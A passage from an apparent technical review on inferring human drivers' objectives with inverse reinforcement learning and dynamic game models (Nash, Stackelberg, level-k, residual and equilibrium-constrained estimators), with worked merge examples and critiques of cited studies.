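Levine and Koltun also had people drive a simulated car in three styles, and learned a reward more flexible than a weighted sum. For the aggressive style, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with the human's 158.2, and 12.5 seconds close in front of other cars, compared with 16.7. The match was worse for tailgating. The learned reward produced an average speed of 97.5 km/h and no time close in front of another car, while the person averaged 115.3 km/h and spent seven seconds there. Levine and Koltun call the learned and human statistics similar, but this overstates the match for tailgating.

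### Sampling the alternatives

The other common remedy replaces the set of all trajectories with a manageable number of plausible ones. Wu and colleagues generate collision-free paths, smooth them by simulating a controller that steers along them, and give each path several speed profiles. Where two cars may meet, they include some profiles in which the driver yields and others in which she goes first. They generate all the candidates only once, before the fit, because changing the weights changes only the candidates' probabilities.

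This makes the method fast. On the freely driven roundabout trajectories, fitting took 6 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for Levine and Koltun's method and 1,800 for one that Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard published in 2015. The 2015 method computes the single best trajectory for the current weights and uses it in place of the whole sum. For the ten drivers behind the truck, the best option has features (0, 1) or (2, 0), never the observed average of (0.2, 0.9), so no weights bring that method's gradient to zero.

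Sampling was also at least as accurate as Levine and Koltun's method. The average distance between predicted and real positions was 0.21 metres, compared with 0.23 for their method, and in merging it was 0.07 compared with 0.14. Wu and colleagues define the alternatives as trajectories with the same start and goal as the recording, which probably helps explain why the errors are so small.

The candidates need to be chosen carefully. Suppose a sampler produces 90 nearly identical ways of following the truck and 10 ways of changing lane. With weights (1, 1), the predicted share of lane changes drops from 73% to 23%, because following appears in the sum nine times as often. To reproduce nine lane changes out of ten, the fit would have to double the cost difference from ln 9 to ln 81, so the estimated weights would depend on the sampler as much as on the drivers.

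Wu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of candidates. In free driving, resampling cut the average error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging, it made the recorded trajectories more probable, but the average error rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. Even coverage of the feature space is a sensible convention, but the drivers' behaviour doesn't show that it's the right one.

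### One driver's weights or everybody's

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) hypothesise that drivers themselves sample possible manoeuvres. They suppose that a driver imagines a handful of manoeuvres, anticipates how each would turn out, and picks one with the maximum-entropy probabilities. To test this, they used NGSIM recordings of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. Each imagined manoeuvre lasts five seconds and ends in the current lane or a neighbouring one, at one of eleven speeds within 5 m/s of the current speed.

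Their features are speed, acceleration in both directions, jerk, the time gaps in front and behind, collisions, and the total braking that the manoeuvre forces on other drivers. They fixed the weight on collisions in advance and learned the rest. To calculate the forced braking, they simulated the surrounding cars. Each car follows its recorded path until the manoeuvre makes the gap to the car ahead too small, then switches to a standard car-following rule.

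In one case, a driver closing on a slower car cared more about speed than comfort and put a high weight on not slowing others down. Moving left would have made the car behind brake. The model gave a move to the right a probability of nearly 75%, and the driver did move right.

Huang and colleagues compared personal weights, fitted to each of 100 drivers, with one shared set fitted to 150 short trajectories from 20 vehicles. They measured the distance between the driver's real position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable candidates. This distance averaged 2.07 metres with personal weights and 2.68 metres with shared weights. The error was 4.50 metres for a conventional pair of rules for car-following and lane-changing, and 4.99 metres when assuming constant velocity.

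Both comparisons favor the winner. The learned models had three guesses each, while the rule-based and constant-velocity models had one. The advantage of personal weights is doubtful because the training and test data overlap. Huang and colleagues split each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of footage into 50 five-second pieces, 35 for training and 15 for testing. Fifty such pieces fit into a minute only if a new one starts about every 1.1 seconds, so most test pieces must share nearly four of their five seconds with a training piece. This test probably exaggerates how much an observer gains by fitting each driver separately, though people surely do differ in how they drive.

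They also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed:

| Version of the model | Test error, personal weights (m) | Test error, shared weights (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| Without the feature for braking forced on others | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Other cars never react | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Other cars' motion forecast by rules | 2.32 | 2.72 |

The feature for forced braking works much like the courtesy term, and it helps even though this model also has a feature for the driver's own interest in the gap behind. This is somewhat better evidence that drivers take others into account, though a driver might also avoid making someone brake hard because that person might not brake in time and could hit him.

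When the other cars never react, the model fits the training data slightly better (an error of 1.53 metres against 1.57 with personal weights) but the test data worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that the normalising sum is the cause. A simulated car that can't brake hits any car that pulls out in front of it, so many lane changes end in a collision and add almost nothing to the sum. The driver then seems to have had fewer alternatives than she really had.

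The last row uses the same learned weights but predicts the surrounding traffic with rules. In the other versions, the surrounding cars start out on the paths they really took, which a vehicle on the road couldn't know in advance. Switching to predicted traffic worsens the results more for personal weights than for shared ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to errors in predicting gaps, which have high weights for most drivers.

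Fitting one driver's objective took about 18 minutes, but the driver is in the camera's view for only one minute. An automated car could still learn its owner's style this way, which is the main use Huang and colleagues have in mind. For unfamiliar drivers nearby, they suggest preparing a range of objectives beforehand and matching each driver to one of them on the road.

### A distribution of objectives

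Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method of this kind in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*. They assume that trajectories with similar features come from similar objectives. One version sorts the training trajectories by their features into a fixed number of clusters and fits one objective to each cluster, using Levine and Koltun's approximation. It assigns a new driver the objective of the cluster that her driving so far most resembles. The other version fits an objective to each training trajectory and assigns a new driver a weighted average of her nearest neighbours' objectives.

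In simulation, where the drivers belonged to two groups with very different weights, the average error in predicted position was 5.6 centimetres with a single objective, 1.0 with two clusters and 0.3 with the nearest-neighbour method. Sun and colleagues then used 270 trajectories of people driving through a German and an American roundabout with little interference from others, and kept 60 of them for testing. The error fell from 9.91 metres with a single objective to 8.67 with three clusters and 6.46 with the nearest-neighbour method, still more than the length of most cars.

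The best number of neighbours was one in simulation, where every additional neighbour made the predictions worse, but nineteen on real data. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise and sparse data, which suggests that we can learn little about a driver from an objective fitted to one short recording.

Sun and colleagues also asked ten students with a technical background in automated driving to judge the results. In one study, each student watched 60 videos of driving generated from the cluster objectives and described the driver's preference as holding a desired speed, minimising acceleration, or neither. The answers matched the clusters well. In the other study, each student saw a real trajectory next to two simulated ones, one generated from a single objective and the other from a distribution of objectives, and said which imitated the real driver better. The students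 favoured both versions of the distribution over the single objective.

The choice between imitations supports the method, though only ten people took part and all of them knew the field. The labelling study is weaker evidence. Its videos showed simulated cars, so the students' answers show only that people can recognise behaviour a car was programmed to produce, such as holding its speed. The students could choose only from descriptions based on the model's own features, and nobody asked the people who had driven through the roundabouts what they had wanted.

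### What has changed since

The exponential rule and its gradient are still in use in 2026, but researchers have replaced much of what surrounds them. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a neural network trained on urban driving, instead of a hand-written rule, to predict how other cars react. The network makes a separate prediction for each of 10 to 30 candidate manoeuvres, and maximum-entropy weights then score the outcomes. They report that plans were better when the predictions depended on the candidate manoeuvre than when they ignored it.

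*SocialTraj* (2025) uses the same likelihood to estimate each vehicle's social value orientation angle, which it passes to a neural network that predicts trajectories. The paper describes the likelihood as concave, which is true for weights in a sum but not generally for an angle that enters through a sine and cosine. The search may therefore stop at the wrong angle.

Other recent work tries to preserve the uncertainty that a single best estimate discards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inverse reinforcement learning has already been used on vehicles in heavy traffic, but that large applications generally learn one reward function and don't indicate how many others would have done as well. A Bayesian method starts with a distribution over possible rewards and narrows it with each observation. In the truck example, it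 would keep the whole line of weight pairs instead of choosing one. The distribution in the roundabout study is different because it describes how drivers vary, not uncertainty about any one driver.

Bayesian methods used to be too slow for all but small problems, because most had to solve the planning problem again for each reward they considered. Bajgar and colleagues estimate *Q-values* instead. A Q-value is the total reward a person can expect from taking a certain action now and acting optimally afterwards. Subtracting the discounted best Q-value of the next moment from the present Q-value gives the reward in a single step, while computing Q-values from rewards would require solving the planning problem. Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, computer games and a highway simulator, so it is not yet clear how well it works on recordings of real traffic.

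Developers of personalised automated cars now also get preferences from sources other than trajectories. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) still calls inferring the driver's internal utility function the most direct way to adapt a planner to her, but also describes a 2023 system in which a language model turns a remark such as "I am in a hurry" into weights. In *Drive My Way* (2026), a language model sets weights, a desired speed and safety thresholds from a scene description and a requested style. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces style to a single number learned from comparisons between pairs of driving examples. These methods suit a passenger who can be asked or can give instructions, so they don't help much with the driver of another car.

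*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) compares five approaches by how closely an automated car matches a particular person's driving style. Inverse reinforcement learning came last with a score of 0.659, behind direct imitation at 0.681 and the paper's own method at 0.706. The scores are close, and matching a person's style is not the same as predicting their response to something new, but the result doesn't support the idea that inferring an objective is the best way to capture how an individual drives. Rahmani and colleagues list imitation learning, reinforcement learning and learned models of the environment as the techniques now widely used to simulate traffic.

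*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (October 2026) applies the classical method to small personal vehicles travelling side by side. It fits non-negative weights by scoring candidate movements over the next three seconds, using the partner's recorded path instead of a predicted one so that prediction errors don't affect the weights. It checks the fit on pairs of drivers left out of the training. On the full data, the average log-likelihood was −3.35 with fitted weights, −3.79 with equal weights and −4.77 for random choice. The candidate closest to what the driver did typically got a probability of about 3.5% with fitted weights, compared with 2.3% with equal weights and 0.8% for random choice.

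However, the planner that finally drove the vehicles used different values for several weights. Fitting weights by ranking candidates at single instants can't reveal problems that build up over a longer run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or turning on the spot.

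## Modelling interacting drivers as players in a game

To estimate one driver's objective, a researcher has to know or assume what the other cars do. Huang and colleagues, for example, used recorded paths and a fixed braking rule. These simplifications are reasonable when the other drivers have little at stake, but they fail when two drivers each adjust to what they expect the other to do.

Suppose driver 1 is on a slip road, slightly ahead of driver 2, who is in the lane she has to join. To open a comfortable gap before the lanes meet, she needs to gain 4 m/s on him. She can speed up by u₁, and he can slow down, which makes his speed change u₂ negative. The part of the 4 m/s still missing is the shortfall, s = 4 − u₁ + u₂. Both drivers dislike changing speed and both dislike a shortfall:

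driver 1's cost = u₁² + θ₁·s²

driver 2's cost = u₂² + θ₂·s²

The weights θ₁ and θ₂ measure how much each driver cares about the gap. Let θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2, so the second driver cares twice as much as the first.

If each driver assumes that the other will hold speed, she speeds up by 2 m/s and he slows down by about 2.7 m/s. Each expects to close only part of the shortfall, but together they overshoot the comfortable gap by 0.7 m/s. If she had known that he would slow by 2.7 m/s, she would have sped up by only 0.7 m/s. But if he had known that she would speed up by so little, he would have slowed by more than 2 m/s.

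This mutual adjustment stops at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither driver can lower their own cost by changing only their own speed. Holding u₂ fixed and setting the slope of driver 1's cost to zero gives u₁ = θ₁·s. The same step for driver 2 gives u₂ = −θ₂·s. Substituting both into the shortfall gives s = 4/(1 + θ₁ + θ₂) = 1, so driver 1 speeds up by 1 m/s and driver 2 slows down by 2 m/s.

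Nash players take each other's choices as given, as the drivers who overshot did, but Nash players' expectations turn out to be correct. If something changes, such as how much one driver cares about the gap, both drivers' choices change together. A model that fixes the other car's path would miss this.

### The parts of a dynamic game

In the merge, each driver makes one decision, but a real encounter unfolds over time. A *dynamic game* models such an encounter with three components, as Peters and colleagues describe. The *dynamics* and each player's *objective* work as they do for a single driver, except that they may depend on every player's states and inputs. The *information structure* specifies what each player knows when choosing an input.

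Peters and colleagues require the dynamics and costs to be smooth enough to differentiate twice, which excludes abrupt events such as physical contact. Because Nash equilibria are very hard to find in general, they look for *local* ones, which satisfy the first-order conditions for every player. A driver at a local equilibrium can't gain from a slightly different speed, but might gain from a completely different manoeuvre.

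### Open-loop and feedback play

In an *open-loop* game, each player sees only the initial state and commits to a whole sequence of inputs. In a *feedback* game, each player observes the current state at every step and follows a rule that maps that state to an input.

Splitting the merge into two halves shows the difference. Each driver picks a speed change in each half and is penalised for the square of each change and for the shortfall left at the end, with the same weights as before.

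| Type of equilibrium | Driver 1's speed changes (m/s) | Driver 2's speed changes (m/s) | Final shortfall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop Nash | 0.57, then 0.57 | −1.14, then −1.14 | 0.57 |
| Feedback Nash | 0.33, then 0.67 | −1.00, then −1.33 | 0.67 |

Open-loop players spread their effort evenly, since the squared penalty is lower for two small changes than for one large one. To find the feedback solution, we first solve the second half, which is the original one-step game with whatever shortfall remains. Driver 1 makes up a quarter of that shortfall and driver 2 makes up half. Each driver therefore holds back in the first half, knowing that the other will later make up part of anything left undone.

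If we use an open-loop model to infer the drivers' weights, no weights fit the feedback motion exactly, because the model requires each driver's two changes to be equal. Minimising the squared violation of the open-loop conditions gives weights of 0.75 and 1.75 instead of 1 and 2.

*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu et al., 2023) gives an example with a sharper contrast. One player wants to lead a second player to a certain point, and the second wants to catch the first. In an open-loop game, the first player treats the second's movements as fixed, so she stays put because moving would take effort and achieve nothing. In a feedback game, the first player moves because the second will follow her.

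They also simulate a motorway version, in which one driver tries to guide another into a particular lane. The first driver puts no weight on her own sideways position and a weight of 8 on the other driver's distance from the target lane. An open-loop model can explain her steering only as a preference about where she drives, because in that model her steering can't affect any other feature in her cost. A real driver who edges towards the lane marking to make somebody open a gap would pose the same problem.

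A feedback equilibrium must also remain an equilibrium from any later state, including states the players never expected to reach. Li and colleagues call this strong time consistency. If driver 2 fails to slow in the first half, driver 1 can still use her rule to choose her next action, whereas under an open-loop plan she would continue as planned.

Open-loop models are easier to compute, and Peters and colleagues argue that they can suit drivers who can't see what is coming or don't think about what they will learn later. They also point out that open-loop solutions have captured interaction when the planner recomputes them every few moments. Recomputing lets a driver correct for surprises, but each plan still ignores how the other driver would react to it.

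### Leaders and followers

In a *Stackelberg* game, the leader chooses first, anticipating how the follower will respond after seeing that choice. If driver 1 leads, she knows that driver 2 will remove two thirds of whatever shortfall she leaves, so she speeds up by only 0.4 m/s. He then slows by 2.4 m/s, leaving a final shortfall of 1.2 m/s. Compared with Nash play, leading cuts her cost from 2 to 1.6 and raises his from 6 to 8.6.

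This structure appeals to designers of automated vehicles because it explicitly represents the vehicle's influence on people, but it makes the calculation harder. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, notes that solving such a game typically means solving one optimisation inside another.

The follower need not respond perfectly. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023) pair a rational leader, such as a robot, with a follower whose inputs vary randomly around the best response according to a maximum-entropy rule. A follower on the road may not see the leader's choice in time, so *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) assumes that the follower chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome and that the leader knows this.

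Someone also has to decide which driver leads. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) assigns the lead by a fixed rule that compares one number for each vehicle. Nobody assigns the lead to real drivers. If both drivers in the merge believe they lead, she speeds up by 0.4 m/s and he slows by 1.3 m/s, each expecting the other to do the rest. The shortfall is then 2.3, more than twice its Nash value.

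In *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, Sarkar (2022) objects to Stackelberg models generally because both drivers must know and accept their roles beforehand. Sarkar cites work by Geary and colleagues in which disagreement over roles led to collisions and to cars stopping on a motorway. The problem is still being studied. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests intersection controllers with both conflicting and consistent role assignments.

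These studies offer little evidence that people drive like leaders and followers. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, compared their Stackelberg model with human driving and found qualitatively similar proportions of crashes and near-crashes as drivers became more inattentive or aggressive. They acknowledge that this isn't a true quantitative validation. Many models that mispredict individual decisions could reproduce such proportions.

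### Drivers who minimise a shared cost

A jointly cooperative model assumes that the drivers act as one team and minimise the sum of their costs. In the merge, the sum is u₁² + u₂² + (θ₁ + θ₂)·s². It depends on θ₁ and θ₂ only through their total and weights both speed changes equally, so both drivers change speed by the same amount, about 1.7 m/s with the original weights. Their combined cost falls from 8 under Nash play to 6.9, but hers rises from 2 to 3.3, so she would have no reason to agree if she cared only about her own cost.

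Drivers don't need to negotiate to reach this solution. If both are prosocial, with a social value orientation of 45 degrees in Schwarting and colleagues' model, each already wants to minimise the sum, so the cooperative choice is a Nash equilibrium.

### One recorded merge, several objectives

Suppose an observer of the merge sees u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −2, and knows the form of the costs but not the weights. The final shortfall s is 1. Under Nash play, u₁ = θ₁·s gives θ₁ = 1, and u₂ = −θ₂·s gives θ₂ = 2, so the observer recovers the original weights.

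If the observer thinks driver 1 expected driver 2 to hold his speed instead of brake, then driver 1 believed that speeding up by 1 would leave a shortfall of 3. Her first-order condition becomes 1 = θ₁·3, which gives θ₁ = 1/3. The observer concludes that she cared little about the shortfall, because she expected it to be large and still sped up by only 1.

If she led, she foresaw that he would reduce the shortfall to (4 − u₁)/3. Her cost was therefore u₁² + θ₁·(4 − u₁)²/9, and u₁ = 1 minimises it only if θ₁ = 3. She must have cared a lot about the shortfall to speed up by 1 m/s, because each extra 1 m/s from her would close it by only 1/3 m/s once he braked less in response.

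| Assumed interaction | Driver 1's concern θ₁ | Driver 2's concern θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | 2 |
| Driver 1 expected driver 2 to hold speed | 1/3 | 2 |
| Driver 1 led | 3 | 2 |
| Driver 2 led | 1 | 4 |
| Both minimised the summed costs | no solution | no solution |

The same driver making the same speed change looks nine times as concerned under one assumption as under another. The cooperative model can't produce the recorded motion, because it makes both speed changes equal in size and the recorded changes are 1 and 2.

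That last result rules out equal cooperation, but not cooperation that favours driver 1. If the team counts driver 1's cost twice as heavily as driver 2's, the recorded motion is optimal for two drivers who both have a concern of 2/3. The merge is an example of a *potential game*, in which a single function captures every player's incentives. Peters and colleagues criticise earlier extensions of inverse reinforcement learning to several players for being limited to such games.

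The models in the first four rows all reproduce the recording exactly, so the observer can't use fit to choose between them. More recordings of the same pair starting from different gaps wouldn't help either. If the drivers needed 8 m/s instead of 4, all four models would predict that both drivers double their speed changes.

Observing driver 1 with a different partner would distinguish between the explanations of her behaviour. Suppose she next merges in front of a truck that she knows will hold its speed whatever she does, and again needs 4 m/s. If θ₁ = 1, as inferred with the Nash model, she should speed up by 2 m/s. If θ₁ = 1/3, from the model in which she expected no reaction, she should speed up by 1 m/s, and if θ₁ = 3, from the model in which she led, by 3 m/s. An automated vehicle that relies on the wrong model could misjudge her by 1 or 2 m/s, even though that model fit the first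 merge perfectly.

### How well does Nash describe drivers?

Nash equilibrium has advantages as a model of traffic. It predicts all the drivers' behaviour at once from a few inputs, and its predictions are mutually consistent. As Sarkar notes, it is also stable, because no driver who expects the others to follow it has a reason to deviate.

The usual justification for the equilibrium rests on strong assumptions, namely that each driver knows everyone's costs, believes everyone is rational, and works out the equilibrium from there. But drivers might also reach it by adjusting to one another. If the two drivers who overshot repeat the merge, each responding to what the other did last time, her speed change goes from 2 to 0.7, 1.3 and 0.9, and settles at 1. This requires repetition but no knowledge of each other's costs. Two strangers usually merge only once, so the argument works better for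 habits that a whole population of drivers has developed over years.

There may also be more than one equilibrium. In one of Sarkar's examples, one car wants to turn right and another is coming straight through. In one equilibrium the turning car stops and the other speeds up, and in another it turns and the other slows down. Each is stable once both drivers expect it, but the Nash concept alone doesn't determine which one they will expect. If they expect different ones, they may both stop or both go. Treating the driver going straight as the leader removes the ambiguity, but this assumes that both drivers accept their roles.

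Sarkar's main objection is that Nash equilibrium predicts people's behaviour poorly in many realistic settings. Drivers under pressure may not reason through the whole game, and even when they do, they may not choose the best response. Behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play, has models for both failings.

*Quantal response* allows for errors in choosing by using the exponential rule of the maximum-entropy model, with a precision λ that is higher the more reliably a driver picks the better option. *Level-k* models limit how deeply drivers reason about each other. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering others' reasoning, a level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver responds to level-1 drivers, and so on. If the level-0 rule is to hold speed, the version of driver 1 who expected driver 2 to hold his speed is a level-1 driver.

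Sarkar compared thirty models of this kind on 12,526 games built from recordings of left and right turns at a busy urban intersection. In each game, drivers first chose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a trajectory for carrying it out. Some models assumed a Nash equilibrium with errors. Others assumed that drivers hope for the best possible outcome, guard against the worst, or respond to drivers of these simple types.

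In the best model overall, each driver picks a good response on the assumption that everybody else will obey the traffic rules. This is a plausible description of ordinary driving, and it needs much less reasoning than an equilibrium. The result isn't conclusive evidence against Nash equilibrium, though, because Sarkar fixed the weights on safety and progress in advance. A model could lose because its account of drivers' reasoning was wrong or because those weights suited it badly. A model in which drivers just follow the rules was slightly better at predicting manoeuvres, with 78% correct against 75%. Sarkar attributes this to the many recorded situations that involved no strategic choice, and the rule-following model did worse in a later analysis restricted to more interactive moments.

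The estimated precision, λ, also varied more between traffic situations than between models. In one version of the Nash model, λ averaged 28 when the light would turn green within ten seconds, but 8 when it would turn amber or red in ten seconds or more. A driver waiting at a red light has an easy decision, and almost any sensible model predicts it correctly. Sarkar also warns that an error term can absorb other kinds of error. If the utilities or the model of reasoning are wrong, the mismatch can lower the estimated λ and be mistaken for human error.

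Sarkar then worked backwards from each observed choice to find the weights on safety and progress that would make it optimal. The analysis covered 4,396 games at an intersection, a roundabout and a crosswalk, with one pair of weights for each game. Every choice was optimal under some pair of weights, whether drivers were assumed to use Nash reasoning, hope for the best or guard against the worst.

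In one of Sarkar's examples, a driver waits to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Her weights on safety and progress add up to 1, and waiting is her best response to the other car if her weight on safety is at least 0.39. If she judges each option by its best possible outcome, a weight of 0.35 is enough. If she judges by the worst outcome, she would wait at any weight, including zero, because turning could leave her worse off even on progress alone. An observer therefore needs to know something about how she reasons before treating her waiting as evidence that she values safety.

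Sarkar had to pick one weight from each range and took the one that gives the chosen action the highest utility. In this example, that weight is 1. The estimated weights clustered near high and low values, and Sarkar concludes that drivers tend to focus on either safety or progress. That may be true, but the selection rule would push the estimates towards the extremes even if it weren't.

Results differed under Sarkar's more restrictive *satisficing* formula, in which a driver judges an option by its safety until it is safe enough for her, and from then on by progress. With Nash reasoning, some safety threshold explained all the choices at the crosswalk and 97% at the roundabout, but only 68% at the intersection. When drivers were assumed to hope for the best, the figures were 67%, 57% and 72%. Sarkar suggests that drivers may weigh safety against progress instead of using a threshold, but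 notes that the weighted fits for the two simpler types relied on an approximate procedure, which finds a solution more easily.

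## Recovering several drivers' objectives from a recorded encounter

Sarkar worked backwards from choices between a handful of manoeuvres. A recorded trajectory contains more evidence, because a driver trades off her objectives at every moment as she steers and accelerates. One way to use this evidence, which Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025) call the direct approach in *Inverse Linear–Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, is to guess every driver's weights, solve the forward game, compare the result with the recording and adjust the guess. They note that this takes a lot of computation, since the game must be solved again for every new guess. The two main algorithms for open-loop games avoid these repeated solutions by using the KKT conditions, the first-order equations that every player's motion must satisfy at an equilibrium.

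### Testing the recording against the equations

In the one-step merge, driver 1's KKT condition was u₁ = θ₁·s. At equilibrium, speeding up slightly more would have cost her exactly as much as it saved her by closing the gap. In a longer encounter she faces this trade-off at every step, and the savings may come seconds later. The equations keep track of these savings with *costates*, written λ. For each driver, the conditions that Peters and colleagues use amount to

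weights × (slopes of her features in her inputs) = Bᵀλₜ

λₜ₋₁ = Aᵀλₜ − weights × (slopes of her features in the state)

A and B describe how the next state depends on the present state and on her inputs. λₜ measures how much her later costs would fall if the next state were slightly larger. The first line means that pressing the pedal a little harder would raise her present cost by as much as it would lower her later costs. The second line computes λₜ backwards, from the last step to the first.

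The *residual method* inserts the recorded states and inputs into these equations, which turns all the slopes into known numbers and leaves only the weights and the costates to find. If the recording were an exact equilibrium, some set of weights would satisfy every equation. In practice none does, so the method picks the weights and costates that minimize the sum of the squared violations. When the cost is a weighted sum of features, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The researcher only has to rule out the useless answer in which every weight is zero, for example by making the weights add up to one.

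The problem also splits into one part per driver. In an open-loop equilibrium, each driver takes the others' inputs as given, and the recording shows what those inputs were, so driver 1's equations contain nothing unknown about driver 2. This has a slightly deflating consequence. With a perfect recording, the open-loop game yields the same weights as a single-driver method that treats the other cars' recorded paths as fixed. The game improves the inference only if the recording is imperfect or the drivers react to each other during the encounter. (It still matters for prediction, where nobody knows the other cars' paths yet.)

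Recordings are rarely perfect. A camera above the road records only positions, so accelerations have to be calculated from them. If each position has an independent error of 10 cm and the camera takes ten frames a second, an acceleration calculated from three successive positions has a typical error of about 24 m/s², more than twice the hardest braking of an ordinary car. Smoothing the path reduces the error but can also remove real movements. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) still attributes the limited practical use of residual methods to their need for full observations.

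Noise does more than make the answer less precise. Suppose the two drivers merge twice under identical conditions, and each time one speeds up by 1 m/s and the other slows down by 2 m/s. Both changes appear 0.2 m/s too large in the first recording and 0.2 m/s too small in the second.

| Recording | Driver 1's change | Driver 2's change | Shortfall | θ₁ from this recording alone | θ₂ from this recording alone |
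|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | −2.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Second | 0.8 | −1.8 | 1.4 | 0.57 | 1.3 |

The true weights are 1 and 2. Given both recordings, the residual method returns 0.79 and 1.66, even though the measurement errors average out to zero. Each equation multiplies the unknown weight by the measured shortfall, so the recording with the larger shortfall, in which both drivers seem to care less, counts more than five times as much as the other.

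### Estimating the motion and the weights together

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, proposed a method that doesn't take the recording at face value. It treats the cars' true states and inputs as unknown, along with the weights and costates, and solves

minimise Σ (measurement − what the sensor should have measured)²

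subject to every player's KKT conditions holding exactly.

The residual method keeps the recorded motion even when it violates the equations. This *equilibrium-constrained* method instead looks for motion that satisfies the equations and stays close to the recording. For the two merges, it finds a single equilibrium as close as possible to both recordings. That equilibrium has speed changes of 1 and −2, so the method recovers the true weights.

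The method easily handles missing measurements. If the sensor doesn't measure speed, the sum has no speed term. The equations still link speed to position through the dynamics, and link both to the drivers' objectives, so the method can reconstruct part of the missing information by assuming that all drivers are at an equilibrium.

The problem is no longer convex, even for the simplest games, because an unknown weight now multiplies an unknown state. For example, the equation θ₁·s = 1 holds for θ₁ = 1 and s = 1, and also for θ₁ = 2 and s = 0.5, but halfway between these solutions, at θ₁ = 1.5 and s = 0.75, the product is 1.125. A search can therefore stop at an answer that is only locally the best, depending on where it starts. Peters and colleagues start from the physically possible motion that best matches the measurements when the game is ignored. They then add the equilibrium conditions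 and adjust the motion and the weights together.

Enforcing the equations can give misleading results with real people, who make mistakes. If driver 1 brakes late because she was looking at her phone, the method cannot represent this as a mistake. It must either treat the late braking as measurement error or find weights that make it look optimal.

### Simulated traffic with noise and missing speeds

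To compare the two methods, Peters and colleagues simulated two cars that each had to reach a point opposite its start while avoiding the other. Each car's objective had five features, which penalised speed, turning, acceleration, closeness to the other car and, near the end of the simulation, distance from its goal. The closeness feature was −log(d²), where d is the distance between the cars, so halving the distance adds about 1.4 to it whether the cars go from 40 metres apart to 20 or from 4 to 2.

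They fixed the weights, computed the equilibrium, and generated 40 noisy recordings at each of 22 noise levels. They made each estimate from a single 25-second encounter, as a real observer usually would have to. They ran every test twice, once with measurements of position, heading and speed, and once without speed. The residual method needs a complete recording, but neither version included the inputs, so they gave it the smoothed motion instead.

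Without noise, both methods reliably recovered the true weights, even when speeds were missing. As noise increased, the residual method's estimates got worse quickly, especially without speeds, while the equilibrium-constrained method's estimates got worse slowly and varied less. For 104 of the 880 recordings, the residual method's weights defined a game for which the solver couldn't find an equilibrium. Without speeds, this happened for 218 recordings, about a quarter. It can happen, for example, when the weight on closeness is far larger than the weights on turning and acceleration. Such weights are useless for prediction, and the equilibrium-constrained method never produced them.

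The other test had five cars on a motorway, each with its own target lane and preferred speed. The equilibrium-constrained method again did better. Withholding the speeds hardly changed the residual method's error in the weights, but it made the motion computed from those weights clearly worse. Peters and colleagues explain that some weights affect the motion much more than others. The residual method doesn't take this into account, because it minimises violations of the equations whatever motion results. The equilibrium-constrained method minimises the mismatch with the measurements directly, so it gives more importance to the weights that most affect the motion.

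As in any recovery test, the simulated drivers followed the assumed model, an open-loop Nash game, so the results test the estimators but not whether real drivers behave this way. Assuming an equilibrium helped the equilibrium-constrained method because the simulated drivers were in one, and it might have hurt if they had not been. The noise varies across the 880 recordings but the drivers' weights do not, so the recordings are less varied than 880 encounters between drivers with different weights would be.

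Menner and Zeilinger had found a similar advantage for constraints over residuals in problems with a single decision-maker, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The residual method is still faster because it solves a simpler problem, and it may be enough for a clean recording of a complete encounter.

### When the recording stops halfway

In their later work, Peters and colleagues also tested the estimators on recordings of only the beginning of an encounter. The two-car game lasted 25 steps, and the recordings covered the first 5 to 15, with 40 noisy recordings for each length. The estimators used each recording to estimate the weights and predict the next ten steps.

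The residual method can use the equations only for steps it has data for, so it has to treat the end of the recording as the end of the game. The equilibrium-constrained method also applies the equations to future steps. These steps add nothing to the sum of measurement errors, but they allow for a driver acting now for the sake of a later benefit. With 5 observed steps, the equilibrium-constrained method did reliably better than the residual method with 15.

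One test case shows why. Car 2 turned left early to avoid car 1 later on. Suppose such a turn increases the distance between the cars from 30 metres to 31 at the time of the turn, and from 2 metres to 3 when they pass each other. The extra metre changes the logarithmic feature by about 0.07 at the turn and 0.81 at the pass. An observer who ignores the later pass therefore needs a weight roughly twelve times as large to explain the same turn. In the test, the equilibrium-constrained method explained the turn with a modest weight on closeness. The residual method could explain it only with an extremely large weight, so it predicted that the cars would quickly drive away from each other.

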